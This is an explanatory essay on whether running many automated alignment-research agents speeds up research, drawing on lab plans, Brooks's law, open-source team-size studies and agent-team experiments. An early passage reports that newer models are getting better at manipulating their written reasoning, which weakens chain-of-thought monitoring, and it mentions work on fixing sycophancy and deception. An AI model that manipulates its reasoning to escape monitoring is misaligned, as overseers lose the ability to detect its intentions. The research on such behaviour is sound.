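# Will Adding Many Automated Researchers Speed Up Alignment Research?

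## The plan to automate alignment research and the question of scale

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, divides the problem in two. Goal alignment concerns whether a system tries to accomplish the goal it is given. Value alignment concerns whether it holds to general principles, such as honesty, when its instructions conflict or its situation is unlike anything in its training. AI companies now plan to give much of this research to AI systems and to run many copies of them at once. Whether one copy can do the work and whether many copies would finish it sooner are separate questions.

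### What the work consists of

Some alignment research looks like ordinary engineering. For example, a model may be sycophantic, giving up a correct answer when the user states a wrong one. A researcher thinks of a training method that might fix this, trains the model with it, measures how often the model still gives in, and checks that it has not become worse at mathematics or following instructions. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied ten such failures, including deception, the invention of unsupported facts, and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

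Researchers are also preparing for models that people cannot easily supervise. In weak-to-strong supervision, they train a strong model on the answers of a much weaker one. The weak model stands in for humans, and the strong one for a future system smarter than humans. They want to know how much of the strong model's ability this training can bring out despite the weak model's mistakes.

A third example is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which researchers check the reasoning a model writes before it answers for signs of bad intentions. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this less and less, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning. Learning how to keep the written reasoning informative is also an alignment problem, but progress on it is much harder to score.

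### Agents and teams of agents

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in a loop, writing code, running it, reading the result and deciding what to do next. An automated researcher is an agent that proposes ideas, runs experiments and reports results with little human help.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a team of nine automated researchers. Each was a copy of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and they worked on weak-to-strong supervision without a manager. Each copy had its own sandbox, a closed workspace where it could run code without disturbing the others. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded snapshots of their code to a store that any of them could download from. A remote server scored their submissions. In the main experiment, each agent started with a different, deliberately vague research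 direction and then chose its own experiments.

Chen and colleagues used a more structured process. Four agents first surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel on one alignment failure. In each round, an agent read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, chose a method, and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any result. A monitoring model compared the code with the paper. If the code passed, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single processor, and a separate evaluator scored the outcome. The agent then posted the result and started the next round in a fresh session with a file of notes, continuing for up to 48 hours. In both studies, the agents cooperated mainly by reading what others had left in a shared location.

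### What the laboratories say they will do

Anthropic's case begins with a shortage of people to pursue promising research directions. "Today's alignment progress is bottlenecked by human researchers," Wen and colleagues write. Time spent on well-specified problems leaves researchers less time for the vaguer and riskier ones, where human judgment matters most. Agents could take over the well-specified problems, and they are much easier to add than people. In principle, one could "compress months of human research into hours by running thousands of AARs in parallel" (AAR is short for automated alignment researcher).

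The qualification "in principle" is important here. The nine agents used about 800 agent-hours (an agent-hour is one agent working for one hour). Split among a thousand agents, that would be 48 minutes each. A single training run in that study could take nearly two hours, even though the researchers had picked small models to keep the runs short.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a similar plan. It promised a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, over four years, to a team that would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and scale it up. In October 2025, OpenAI set its current targets of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of running these systems on hundreds of thousands of processors and added, "We may totally fail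 at this goal," according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

OpenAI has met the earlier target by its own measurements. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, defines the intern as a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. Fortune (2026) describes the more ambitious 2028 system as able to set its own research questions. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, list that system first among the company's three goals, and expect that by then AI systems may do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research alongside its own staff. They also think that alignment will not progress enough without such help. OpenAI intends to use the same system for alignment research,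 since in its words "an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher."

The agents are some way from that. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that in October 2026 agents finished, without human intervention, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share was 35%, up from 13%. Success rates also varied by the kind of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves a model to its users. At this rate of improvement, the figures will soon be out of date. But even success rates of 100% would not show what a thousand agents can do together, because the figures measure how well one agent does one task.

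### More, sooner or cheaper

"Accelerating research" can mean at least three things: a larger team may produce more in total, finish a given piece of work sooner, or produce more per dollar. People often treat evidence for one of these as evidence for the others.

Elapsed time is the calendar time a project takes from start to finish, not the total work done or its total cost. The speed-up from a change is the old elapsed time divided by the new one, so a project that used to take 100 hours and now takes 40 has a speed-up of 2.5.

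Suppose that one agent needs 100 hours to complete a study, and that an agent costs $20 an hour while it works and nothing while it waits. The study then costs $2,000. Now add nine more agents. What happens depends on how they are used:

- **Separate studies.** Each agent does a study of its own. The team completes ten studies in 100 hours, but each one still takes 100 hours.
- **One study, divided.** Suppose that 20 of the 100 hours consist of work that one agent must do before the rest can start. The ten agents share the other 80 hours, at 8 hours each, and each also spends 12 hours reading the others' messages and fitting the pieces together. The study takes 20 + 8 + 12 = 40 hours. The team works 220 agent-hours in all, which costs $4,400.
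- **One search, different ideas.** Suppose instead that the study is a hunt for a method that works. Testing an idea takes 10 hours and one idea in ten succeeds, so a lone agent needs 100 hours on average. If ten agents test ten unrelated ideas at a time, the chance that at least one succeeds in any round is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. They need about 1.5 rounds on average.
- **One search, the same ideas.** If all ten agents think of the same idea in every round, they search no faster than one agent and cost ten times as much.

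| Arrangement | Studies per 100 hours | Elapsed time per study | Speed-up | Cost per study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 | 100 hours | 1 | $2,000 |
| Ten agents, separate studies | 10 | 100 hours | 1 | $2,000 |
| Ten agents, one study divided | 2.5 | 40 hours | 2.5 | $4,400 |
| Ten agents, one search, different ideas | about 6.5 | about 15 hours | about 6.5 | about $3,100 |
| Ten agents, one search, the same ideas | 1 | 100 hours | 1 | $20,000 |

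The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Separate studies give the most output but no speed-up. The search with different ideas gives the largest speed-up, though each study takes 50% more resources.

Anthropic's experiment shows how easily the three can differ in practice. Its nine agents worked for five days and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including the computing power for training. For the human baseline, two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods. Chen and colleagues put the pay of Anthropic's human researchers at $150 an hour. At that rate, and assuming eight-hour days, their time cost $16,800, before any computing. So the agents cost roughly the same, took a little less calendar time, and got a far better result. This is strong evidence of more output per dollar on this problem, but it gives no speed-up figure, because the humans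 never reached the agents' result and nobody measured how long a single agent would have needed to reach it.

OpenAI's figures should also be read with care, because neither of them measures a speed-up, and OpenAI does not claim that they do. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, which is a measure of input. The number of experiments per researcher, which is closer to a measure of output, reached a record that month, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown considerably. It expects the overall pace of research to lag behind such metrics because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort. By August the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent time a day, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported in November that the bill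 for some researchers had reached $23,000 a day.

Elapsed time matters most for alignment because a method for supervising a very capable model is most useful if it exists before the model does. OpenAI says it cannot assume that alignment and safety will keep pace with capabilities, and the same automated researchers will be working on both. Ten good studies finished a year late may be worth less than one finished on time. Output still matters because a field with many open problems benefits from working on them in parallel, and cost limits team size.

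### Tasks with a score and tasks without one

How far a team of agents can go also depends on whether anything can tell them that they are making progress. An outcome-gradable task is one whose result a computer can score automatically. Weak-to-strong supervision, as Wen and colleagues set it up, is such a task. Their score is the "performance gap recovered":

(score of the strong model after weak teaching − score of the weak teacher) ÷ (score of the strong model trained on correct answers − score of the weak teacher)

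For example, a weak teacher might get 60% of questions right, while a strong model might reach 80% when trained on correct data and 75% when trained on the weak teacher's data. The gap recovered is then 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. An agent can submit an attempt, read this score and try again without waiting for a person.

Chen and colleagues built a comparable score for their ten failures. For each benchmark, they computed how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closed, as a share of that gap. They then took the geometric mean of these shares across several benchmarks. Because the geometric mean multiplies the shares, a method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero overall, so an agent cannot score well by improving only one.

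A fuzzy task has no clear scoring rule, and someone has to judge the result. Chen and colleagues give the example of eliciting a model's latent knowledge, which means getting it to output what it has learned even where nobody can check the answer. Deciding which research projects are worth starting is also fuzzy. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that the company chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that alignment research is often fuzzier than research into making models more capable. Even a task with a score tends to become partly fuzzy when someone wants to use the result, because a method that wins on a benchmark must also run efficiently on real hardware and fit a company's existing systems.

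Anthropic hopes that the scored tasks will help with tasks that lack scores. If agents found weak-to-strong methods that worked across many domains, researchers could use those methods to train agents to judge fuzzy work. This hope is reasonable, but agents would have to find such methods before the plan could cover most of alignment research. Until then, evidence that agents can raise scores applies only to the part of the field with scored tasks.

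### What could hold a large team back

Managers of software projects met the problem of scale long ago, and Brooks's law, the rule that adding people to a late project makes it later, is their best-known statement of it. For automated researchers there are five possible limits:

- **Communication:** the more agents there are, the more each of them may have to read and write to keep up with the rest.
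- **Integration:** pieces that agents produce separately must be combined into one working or coherent result, and pieces that work alone can fail together.
- **Duplication:** copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas, so an extra copy may only repeat what others have tried.
- **Serial steps:** some steps cannot start until an earlier one has finished, however many agents are waiting.
- **Checking:** somebody must establish that the results are sound, and Anthropic suggests that this, rather than a shortage of ideas, could become the core bottleneck in alignment research.

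## What happens when people are added to software projects

In the mid-1960s Frederick Brooks managed the development of OS/360, the operating system for a family of IBM computers. At the peak more than a thousand people worked on it. It came out late, cost several times the estimate, and performed poorly until several releases later. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) traced much of this kind of trouble to managers estimating work in man-months. Twelve man-months can mean three people for four months or twelve people for one month. Both cost the same, and managers assumed that both would also get the same amount of work done.

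### Brooks's law and its causes

Brooks wrote that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He called this an outrageous oversimplification, and it applies only to people who join a project that is already behind schedule. They take up the time of people who are already working, and the manager has to divide the work again. Much of the remaining work is also testing, which is hard to share. People who join at the start avoid these problems because they learn the project along with everyone else and the work is divided only once. Brooks separately argued that large teams are inefficient, though he accepted that very large systems need them.

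He gave three reasons why people and months are not interchangeable. One is that each newcomer must learn the technology, the goals and the plan of work. Nobody can do part of this learning for them, so the total training effort grows in proportion to the number of newcomers.

Communication grows faster than that. If each person on a team of n must coordinate with every other, the team has n(n−1)/2 communication channels. (Each person has n−1 colleagues, and dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice.) That makes 10 channels for 5 people, 45 for 10 and 1,225 for 50.

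Brooks drew the consequence as a curve. As people join, the elapsed time falls at first and then rises again. A simple formula gives the same shape. Let W be the hours of work that the team can divide, and c the working hours that each pair spends on coordination over the whole project. The total is then W + c × n(n−1)/2, and n people share it:

elapsed time = W/n + c(n−1)/2

Suppose that W is 1,000 hours and c is 5 hours.

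| People | Channels | Own share of the work | Coordination per person | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 200 hours | 10 hours | 210 hours |
| 10 | 45 | 100 hours | 22.5 hours | 122.5 hours |
| 20 | 190 | 50 hours | 47.5 hours | 97.5 hours |
| 50 | 1,225 | 20 hours | 122.5 hours | 142.5 hours |

The fastest team has √(2W/c) people, which is 20 in this example, and a team of 50 is slower than a team of 10. The numbers are invented, and the formula describes the worst case, in which everyone depends on everyone else. In a well-divided project, most pairs of people have little to discuss.

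Brooks's third reason is that some tasks cannot be divided at all. His example is pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women a manager assigns to it. In software the main example is debugging, where one step often has to wait for the result of another. Brooks's rule of thumb was to give a third of the schedule to planning, a sixth to writing code and half to testing. Extra programmers are therefore most useful in the shortest phase. (Amdahl's law turns the same observation into a formula.)

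### How a late project gets later

In Brooks's example, three people have four months to do 12 man-months of work, but the first month's work takes them two, leaving nine man-months still to do. If nobody joins, they will finish at the end of month five, one month late. To finish on time, the manager adds two people.

One of the three experienced people spends the third month training the two newcomers while the other two keep working. At the end of that month, 7 man-months of work remain. If training is the only delay, the five people could finish in another 1.4 months, about two and a half weeks earlier than the original three would have finished alone.

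Brooks concluded that the project would finish just as late as if nobody had joined because he also counted the effects of redividing the work. The team had divided it into three parts and must now divide it into five, so some finished work no longer fits and testing takes longer. For the end date to slip back to month five, these effects must add another 3 man-months, a third of all the work that remained when the newcomers arrived. Brooks gave no measurement of this extra work. Whether his law holds for a particular project may therefore depend less on training than on how much work the team loses by redividing it.

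### The surgical team

Brooks thought a small team would be too slow to build a very large system. He estimated that OS/360 had taken 5,000 man-years. Suppose ten excellent programmers had built it instead, each seven times as productive as a mediocre one, and that having fewer people to talk to had made them another seven times as productive. They would still have needed ten years, and the product might have been obsolete by then.

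His remedy was the surgical team, an idea he credited to Harlan Mills. One person, the surgeon, designs the program, writes the code and tests it. A copilot knows all the code and discusses the design with the surgeon, who makes the decisions. The other eight support them: an administrator, an editor, two secretaries, a clerk who keeps the records, a toolsmith, a tester, and an expert in the programming language. If the nine others each communicated only with the surgeon, the team would have nine lines of communication instead of the 45 needed for all ten people to communicate with one another.

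The gain is larger when there are many such teams. Two hundred people working as equals have 19,900 possible communication channels, whereas the 20 surgeons leading them in teams have 190 among themselves. Brooks added that a system architect should design the whole system from the top down, so that it follows one set of ideas.

The evidence Brooks offered was thin. A single small trial had gone extremely well, and he described a mistake of his own on OS/360. The manager of ten architects said that they could write the system's specifications in ten months, three months more than the schedule allowed. Another manager had 150 programmers who would otherwise be idle, and promised that they could finish on time. Brooks gave them the job. They finished three months late anyway, their specifications were worse, and he estimated that the specifications' lack of unity added a year to debugging.

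### Evidence from real projects

Brooks argued mainly from experience, but others have since looked for the pattern in data. COCOMO II, a cost model that Barry Boehm and colleagues published in 2000, estimates effort from the size of a program raised to an exponent. The exponent ranges from 0.91 to about 1.23, depending on five ratings, including one for how well the team works together. With average ratings it is about 1.10, so a program twice as long takes about 2.14 times the effort. This is only indirect evidence about adding people, because the exponent applies to program size, not team size.

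Most studies of companies that do look at team size find that larger teams are less productive. Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2015) review several of them in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*. One covered more than 4,000 industrial projects and found that doubling the team did not halve the time. Another, of 99 European Space Agency projects, found lower productivity in larger teams. But there is some evidence of economies of scale, mostly in software maintenance, where a team can handle many small changes in one batch.

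Open-source projects offer far more detail, because their full history is public. Each saved change, called a commit, is labeled with its author's name and the time. In the 2010s, two research groups with members at ETH Zurich used these records from GitHub, a site that hosts code, and reached opposite conclusions.

*How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum* (Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi, 2014) studied 164 projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors, comparing the number of commits in each five-day period with the number of developers active in it. On average, output grew as the number of active developers raised to the power 4/3, so doubling the developers multiplied output by about 2.5. This superlinear growth (growth with an exponent above 1) was weaker in larger projects and mostly confined to those with no more than 30 to 40 developers.

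They proposed two explanations. The first is that developers prompt each other to act. For example, one person's change may contain a bug that another fixes, or make a new feature possible. The second is statistical. A few developers produce far more than the rest, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. This explanation doesn't require the newcomers to make anyone else more productive.

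Scholtes and colleagues studied 58 popular projects, each with at least 50 developers over its history. They measured output over seven days by counting the characters added, deleted or replaced. But they counted everyone who had made a commit in the past 295 days as a team member, because developers who stayed away longer seldom returned. Total output grew only as team size to the power 0.14, or 0.25 when they counted commits instead of characters. Doubling the team therefore raised total output by 10% to 19%, and output per member fell by more than 40%.

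Neither study tests Brooks's law as he stated it, because neither looks at projects that were running late. Output per person can also fall without delaying a project. If ten people get 50% more done than five, each does less, but the team still finishes sooner. Scholtes and colleagues found that in one project, ZF2, output per member fell so steeply that total output shrank as the team grew. That is closer to what Brooks described, although output may have shrunk because the project was mature and had less left to do.

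### Why the two groups disagreed

The choice of measure is one possible reason. Scholtes and colleagues objected that a count of commits must grow at least in proportion to the team, because n active developers make at least n commits. Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, replied with a counterexample. Suppose the most productive developer makes 10 commits and each further developer makes fewer, following a particular declining curve. Five developers then make 32 commits and 25 make 86, so a team five times as large makes only 2.7 times as many commits. Maillart and Sornette are right, because a minimum level of output does not determine how fast output grows.

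Scholtes and colleagues also raise a stronger objection, that developers in large teams tend to split their work into smaller commits to avoid conflicts with one another, so the number of commits can rise without any more work getting done. Counting characters is also flawed, because a one-line fix for a security hole may take days but counts for almost nothing.

The length of the time window may matter even more. Imagine a project with five regular developers who each make ten commits a week, and 45 other people who each make one commit at some point in a 295-day window. Over the whole window, this team of 50 averages about one commit per member per week, while the five regulars alone average ten. Output per member appears to have fallen by 90%, although nobody has slowed down.

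A five-day window can mislead in the opposite direction. Before a release, more people are active and each works harder, so output rises faster than the number of developers, even if the extra people did not cause the extra effort.

Maillart and Sornette attribute the disagreement mainly to the choice of projects. In their sample, 134 of the 164 projects had fewer than 50 developers, while Scholtes and colleagues had deliberately chosen larger ones. Maillart and Sornette concluded that their result held for up to 30 to 50 people working at the same time, and that the opposite might hold for larger projects.

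Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, applied each group's method to the other group's projects. If the choice of projects were the main reason the two groups disagreed, switching projects should have reversed each method's answer, but mostly it did not.

| Method | Superlinear among Sornette's projects | Superlinear among Scholtes's projects |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette and colleagues, original | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
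| Sornette and colleagues, without the filter | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| Scholtes and colleagues, original | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| Scholtes and colleagues, without the first 330 days | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

They found a bias in each method. Sornette and colleagues estimated a separate growth exponent for each 250-day period, and apparently kept only the exponents that differed from zero with high statistical confidence. An exponent near zero means extra people added almost no output, so this filter removed many of the periods that were the strongest evidence against their conclusion. They also counted edited files, although they described their measure as commits.

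Scholtes and colleagues' results were biased by data from the start of each project. Developers often work in private and then upload a large amount of finished code when the public project has only one or two contributors, which makes very small teams look extraordinarily productive. Gut and Goldman corrected both biases and used all the projects, which roughly halved the gap between the two methods, from 99 percentage points to 49. The length of the windows, which they did not vary, could account for some of the remaining gap.

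The best single estimate comes from *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022), a larger study by a team that included Scholtes and both his earlier coauthors. The study used eight measures of output and 201 projects, chosen to span team sizes from 2 to 1,711. It counted people and output over the same 42 weeks, which avoids the mismatch in the earlier study. Doubling the team was associated with 13% to 21% less output per member, depending on the measure, so total output rose by 58% to 74%, far more than Scholtes and colleagues had found. Among teams with similar patterns of collaboration, the loss per member was larger, at 22% to 30%.

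Even so, team size alone explained no more than 11% of the variation in output per member. Results for small teams are also unsettled. Gut and Goldman describe a study by Murić and colleagues of projects with fewer than 20 contributors, which found that output grew faster than team size, though this effect weakened beyond ten people. Productivity was higher where a few developers did most of the work and the others contributed occasionally, rather as in a surgical team.

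Large teams probably get less done per person, but usually more in total. All of these studies compare existing teams, rather than experimentally adding people to some projects and not to others. A project that is going well may attract contributors, so a team may be large because its output is high.

### Predictions for teams of agents

A company can copy an AI agent almost instantly, and the copy starts with the same knowledge as the original and never resigns. Some of the causes of delay that Brooks described for human programmers should therefore matter much less for agents, though others should remain.

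A copied agent should need very little training if the copy includes the original's working memory. All copies of a model share its general knowledge, but what an agent has learned about a particular project is in its current session and its notes. An agent that starts without these has to read about the project as a new employee would, though it reads much faster and doesn't take up a colleague's time. Chen and colleagues' agents did this in every round, when they opened a fresh session with a file of notes. This is a form of staff turnover, because the team loses whatever the notes omit. Adding agents to a late project should therefore do less harm than adding people, and the harm should depend on how good the notes are.

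Dividing the work again should still slow a project down. If three agents are each writing a third of a program and two more join, someone must redraw the boundaries, and some finished work may become useless even if all five agents know the same things. Agents can redo that work quickly, so the delay may be short, but it should be longer when the parts depend more closely on one another. If a newcomer can test a separate idea on its own, the work doesn't have to be divided again. In a search for a better training method, like the one Wen and colleagues ran, agents that join late should be nearly as useful as the original ones, as long as they have new ideas to test.

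The number of communication channels depends on how a team divides its work, so it should grow for agents as it does for people. Copies of an agent start with identical knowledge, but an hour later each has seen different results. A shared forum lets each agent post a result only once, but the other agents still have to read it. If every agent reads one post from every other agent, nine agents do 72 readings in total and a thousand agents do 999,000.

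However, each exchange should take agents much less time, since they read quickly and need no meetings. In the formula above, cutting the time per exchange by a factor of 100 raises the best team size only tenfold, from 20 to 200, if every agent must still keep up with every other. Even so, agent teams should be able to grow well beyond human ones before extra members slow them down.

Steps that must happen one after another should limit agents just as they limit people. Adding agents cannot shorten the time between one training run and the next, although using faster agents can.

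Sornette and colleagues suggested that a larger group is more likely to include an exceptionally productive person. This possible advantage should be smaller for automated researchers. Copies of one model have the same abilities, so adding copies does not improve the odds of finding a better researcher, though it may improve the odds that one of them gets lucky.

The surgical team should work for agents in a simpler form. An agent can do its own clerical work and already knows the programming language, so most of the supporting roles are unnecessary. One agent would make the design decisions while others build and test the parts. On closely connected work, such a team should do better than the same number of agents working as equals, until the lead agent can no longer keep up with what the others produce. A lead should add much less to a set of independent experiments, because they have no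 common design to keep consistent.

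## The cost of communication in teams of agents

Counting channels shows how fast communication grows, but not how much of a team's time it takes. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) give two simple formulas for that share and measure it in teams of up to nine agents. They work at General Reasoning, a company that trains language models to cooperate.

### Two models of the cost

Suppose that every channel takes a fraction c of the working time of the agent at each end. If all n agents talk to one another, each agent has n−1 channels, so the share of time it spends coordinating is:

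c(n − 1)

Now suppose that the agents form a reporting tree, in which each agent talks only to the one above it and those directly below it. The whole team then has only n−1 channels. Each channel has two ends, so there are 2(n−1) ends to spread over n agents, and the average share is:

2c(n − 1)/n

Let c be 0.05, so each channel takes three minutes of every hour. The time left for the task, measured in full-time workers, is n × (1 − share).

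| Agents | Share, everyone talks to everyone | Useful work | Share, reporting tree | Useful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 4.0 workers | 8% | 4.6 workers |
| 10 | 45% | 5.5 workers | 9% | 9.1 workers |
| 15 | 70% | 4.5 workers | 9.3% | 13.6 workers |
| 20 | 95% | 1.0 worker | 9.5% | 18.1 workers |
| 100 | impossible | none | 9.9% | 90.1 workers |

When everyone talks to everyone, a team does the most useful work with 10 or 11 agents, who do the work of about 5.5. At 21 agents, communication takes all of the team's time. In the tree, communication always takes less than 10% of the team's time, so every extra agent adds about 0.9 of a worker, and 100 agents do the work of 90. Whether a team has a best size therefore depends on its structure. Reducing the time that communication takes only moves the peak. With c at 0.005, a fully connected team does best with about 100 agents, who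 do the work of about 50.

The formula in the previous section assumed that each pair of agents spends a fixed number of hours communicating over the whole project, as when two agents agree once on how their parts will connect. Here, the channels take up time for as long as the project lasts. Real teams have both kinds of communication. Cutting communication time a hundredfold raises the best team size only tenfold under the first assumption, but about a hundredfold under the second.

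Agents near the top of the tree spend much more time coordinating than the average agent. At 5% of an agent's time per channel, one lead can talk to at most 20 others, so a team of 100 needs layers. For example, a lead could have nine sub-leads, with ten workers under each. The lead would spend 45% of its time coordinating, each sub-lead 55%, and each worker 5%. A message from a worker to someone in another branch would also pass through three other agents. The tree works well only if such messages are rare, which depends on the task.

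### What teams of agents spend

Zarov and colleagues trained a model, Avalon-M1-Mini, to work in teams. One copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others as specialists. The copies differ only in their roles and in what they have seen. They share files and a message board, where each agent chooses which channels to follow in full, in preview or not at all. The training rewarded the team for its joint result under a time limit, without estimating each agent's contribution.

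The researchers measured the share of working time that agents spent on actions directed at other agents or at the organisation. On long tasks, such as building software, this share rose from 12% with one specialist to 30% with eight.

In a rough check, the tree formula comes closer to the measurements. A chief executive and one specialist have a single channel and spend 12% of their time coordinating, which implies that c is 0.12. With that value, nine agents would spend 96% of their time coordinating if they all talked to one another, and 21% if they were arranged in a tree. The measured figure is 30%, much closer to the prediction for the tree. When Zarov and colleagues fitted both formulas to all the team sizes, only the tree formula fitted well.

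The researchers put a chief executive at the top, but the agents developed the rest of the structure during training. At first, every specialist typically reported to the chief executive. Later, the chief executives hired more lead engineers, whose share of hires on software projects rose from about 1% to 11%. The lead engineer built much of the software while the others extended and tested it, much as in Brooks's surgical team. Specialists read the lead's work record 15 times as often as they read another colleague's. The lead used only 6.5% of its actions for coordination, compared with 31% for the others.

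Some coordination is useful because it divides the work and catches errors. Small teams scored best when they spent 5% to 15% of their time on it, and large teams when they spent 15% to 20%. The largest teams averaged 30%, which may have been too much, although a team may also coordinate more because its task is going badly.

Lines of code grew as the number of specialists to the power 0.41, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much code as one. Communication explains only part of why output grew more slowly than team size. After time spent on coordination, a team with one specialist has about 1.8 workers' worth of time left and a team with eight has 6.3, or 3.6 times as much.

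Zarov and colleagues warn against taking the exponent literally. It is calculated from the number of specialists, which leaves out the chief executive, who also works. If output were proportional to the size of the whole team, this method would still give an exponent of about 0.73 instead of 1. The range of one to eight specialists is also narrow, and lines of code measure the quantity of work, not its value.

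Many of the tasks also had a fixed target, such as rewriting an existing software library, which leaves little for extra agents to add. The exponent was 0.31 on these tasks and 0.66 on open-ended ones, where eight specialists wrote about 3.9 times as much as one, roughly in line with the time they had available. Communication may therefore account for most of the loss when there is enough work for every agent. With an exponent of 0.66, doubling the number of specialists raises output by 58%, at the bottom of the range that Gote and colleagues found for human open-source teams.

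### A team or a longer run

Teams usually produce better results than a single agent, but they use far more computing power. Avalon's teams of eight specialists beat a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks and scored an average of 3.6 points higher across all 16. On most benchmarks, the teams generated four to eight times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) as the single agent.

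To separate the two effects, Zarov and colleagues made a single agent keep working until it had written as many tokens as the team. On the benchmarks where the team had done better, the longer run gave the single agent about four fifths of the team's gain. They also ran eight agents that never communicated and had another copy of the model choose the best answer. On average, the chosen answers scored within a point of the team's. Most of the improvement in quality therefore came from doing more work rather than from communication.

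The team's advantage was speed. The single agent with equal tokens took about three times as long as the team, for example 132 minutes instead of 48 on a difficult mathematical proof. The eight separate agents took about 1.8 times as long as the team, partly because the choice had to wait for the slowest agent. Zarov and colleagues calculated these times from logs, assuming a fixed generation speed, to remove delays caused by busy servers.

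Nine agents were thus about three times as fast as one agent doing the same amount of writing. But compared with one agent that stops when it thinks it has finished, the team took between 0.7 and 2.6 times as long on most benchmarks, so it usually delivered a better answer somewhat later. Hiring and planning also take time at the start. On research and engineering problems lasting up to 12 hours, teams with two or four specialists fell behind a single agent at first and overtook it after about 25 minutes.

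Training seems to matter too. Two other models, which had not been trained to work in this kind of team, each scored lower as a team than alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. This may just be because they were unfamiliar with the tools.

Commercial models also vary widely. In Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT 6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each built 50 web applications, first alone and then while leading up to five subagents at once. Each model ran at two effort settings, which control how much it reasons.

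| Model and effort | Score, alone → team | Cost of team ÷ cost alone | Median minutes, alone → team | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6% → 84.9% | 2.5 | 12.4 → 11.9 | 1.04 |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% → 90.4% | 1.8 | 38.4 → 27.6 | 1.39 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% → 91.2% | 2.2 | 20.3 → 26.6 | 0.76 |
| Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% → 93.2% | 5.1 | 74.7 → 174.1 | 0.43 |

Only the first change in score was statistically significant, and each arrangement ran once. The speed-ups depended on how the lead organised the work. Sol's lead divided the application among subagents within the first few minutes and tested the result itself. Opus's lead usually wrote an agreement on how the parts would fit together, then sent out one wave of builders or testers after another. Working in this sequence made the team slower than a single agent, even though the lead could run five subagents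 at once.

Most of the extra cost came from reading, which agents do quickly but companies still pay for. Each subagent keeps its own copy of the specification and its own working notes, and the model processes both again at every step. At maximum effort, Opus's subagents read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application, compared with 55 million for a single agent.

### Which tasks suit a team

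The same team can do very well on one kind of task and badly on another. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and structure. In the first kind, agents worked separately and the system combined their answers. In the second, a coordinator assigned and checked the work. In the third, agents talked directly to one another. The fourth had both a coordinator and direct conversation. All had the same tools and the same total computing budget.

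Teams with a coordinator had the largest gain, doing 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, a task that divides well into parts. Agents that talked directly did 9.2% better than a single agent at finding information on the web. But every kind of team did worse at planning a sequence of moves in a game, by 39% to 70%. Each move depends on the ones before it, so a single agent benefits from having the whole history. A team has to compress that history into messages, which use up part of the same budget.

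A coordinator that checked the agents' work also limited the spread of mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimate that teams of agents working separately amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. Reducing communication can therefore increase errors, because agents that never communicate cannot correct each other.

They also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could solve more than 45% of a task. That threshold did not hold in the test by Vals AI, where Sol alone scored 77.6% at medium effort and still gained 7.3 points from a team. Budgets may explain the difference. Sol's team cost 2.5 times as much as the single agent, whereas Kim and colleagues divided a fixed budget among the agents. A company that adds agents usually adds computing power too, so the fair comparison is with a single agent given the same larger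 budget. The Vals AI test did not include such an agent. The closest case was Sol working alone at maximum effort, which scored 89% to the team's 84.9%, but cost $4.82 per application instead of $3.07 and took three times as long.

Zarov and colleagues found a similar split between tasks. On a benchmark of professional work, the score rose from 21.4% with a single agent to 37.0% with eight specialists. On mathematical proofs, it rose from 23.8% to 45.2% with four specialists, then fell to 39.0% with eight. On hard programming problems, it rose from 27.5% to 35.3% with two specialists, but fell to 23.5% with eight. These teams communicated in roughly a tree structure, so performance can peak in practice even with a structure for which the formula has no maximum. The formula counts the time agents have left for the task, but not how well they use it.

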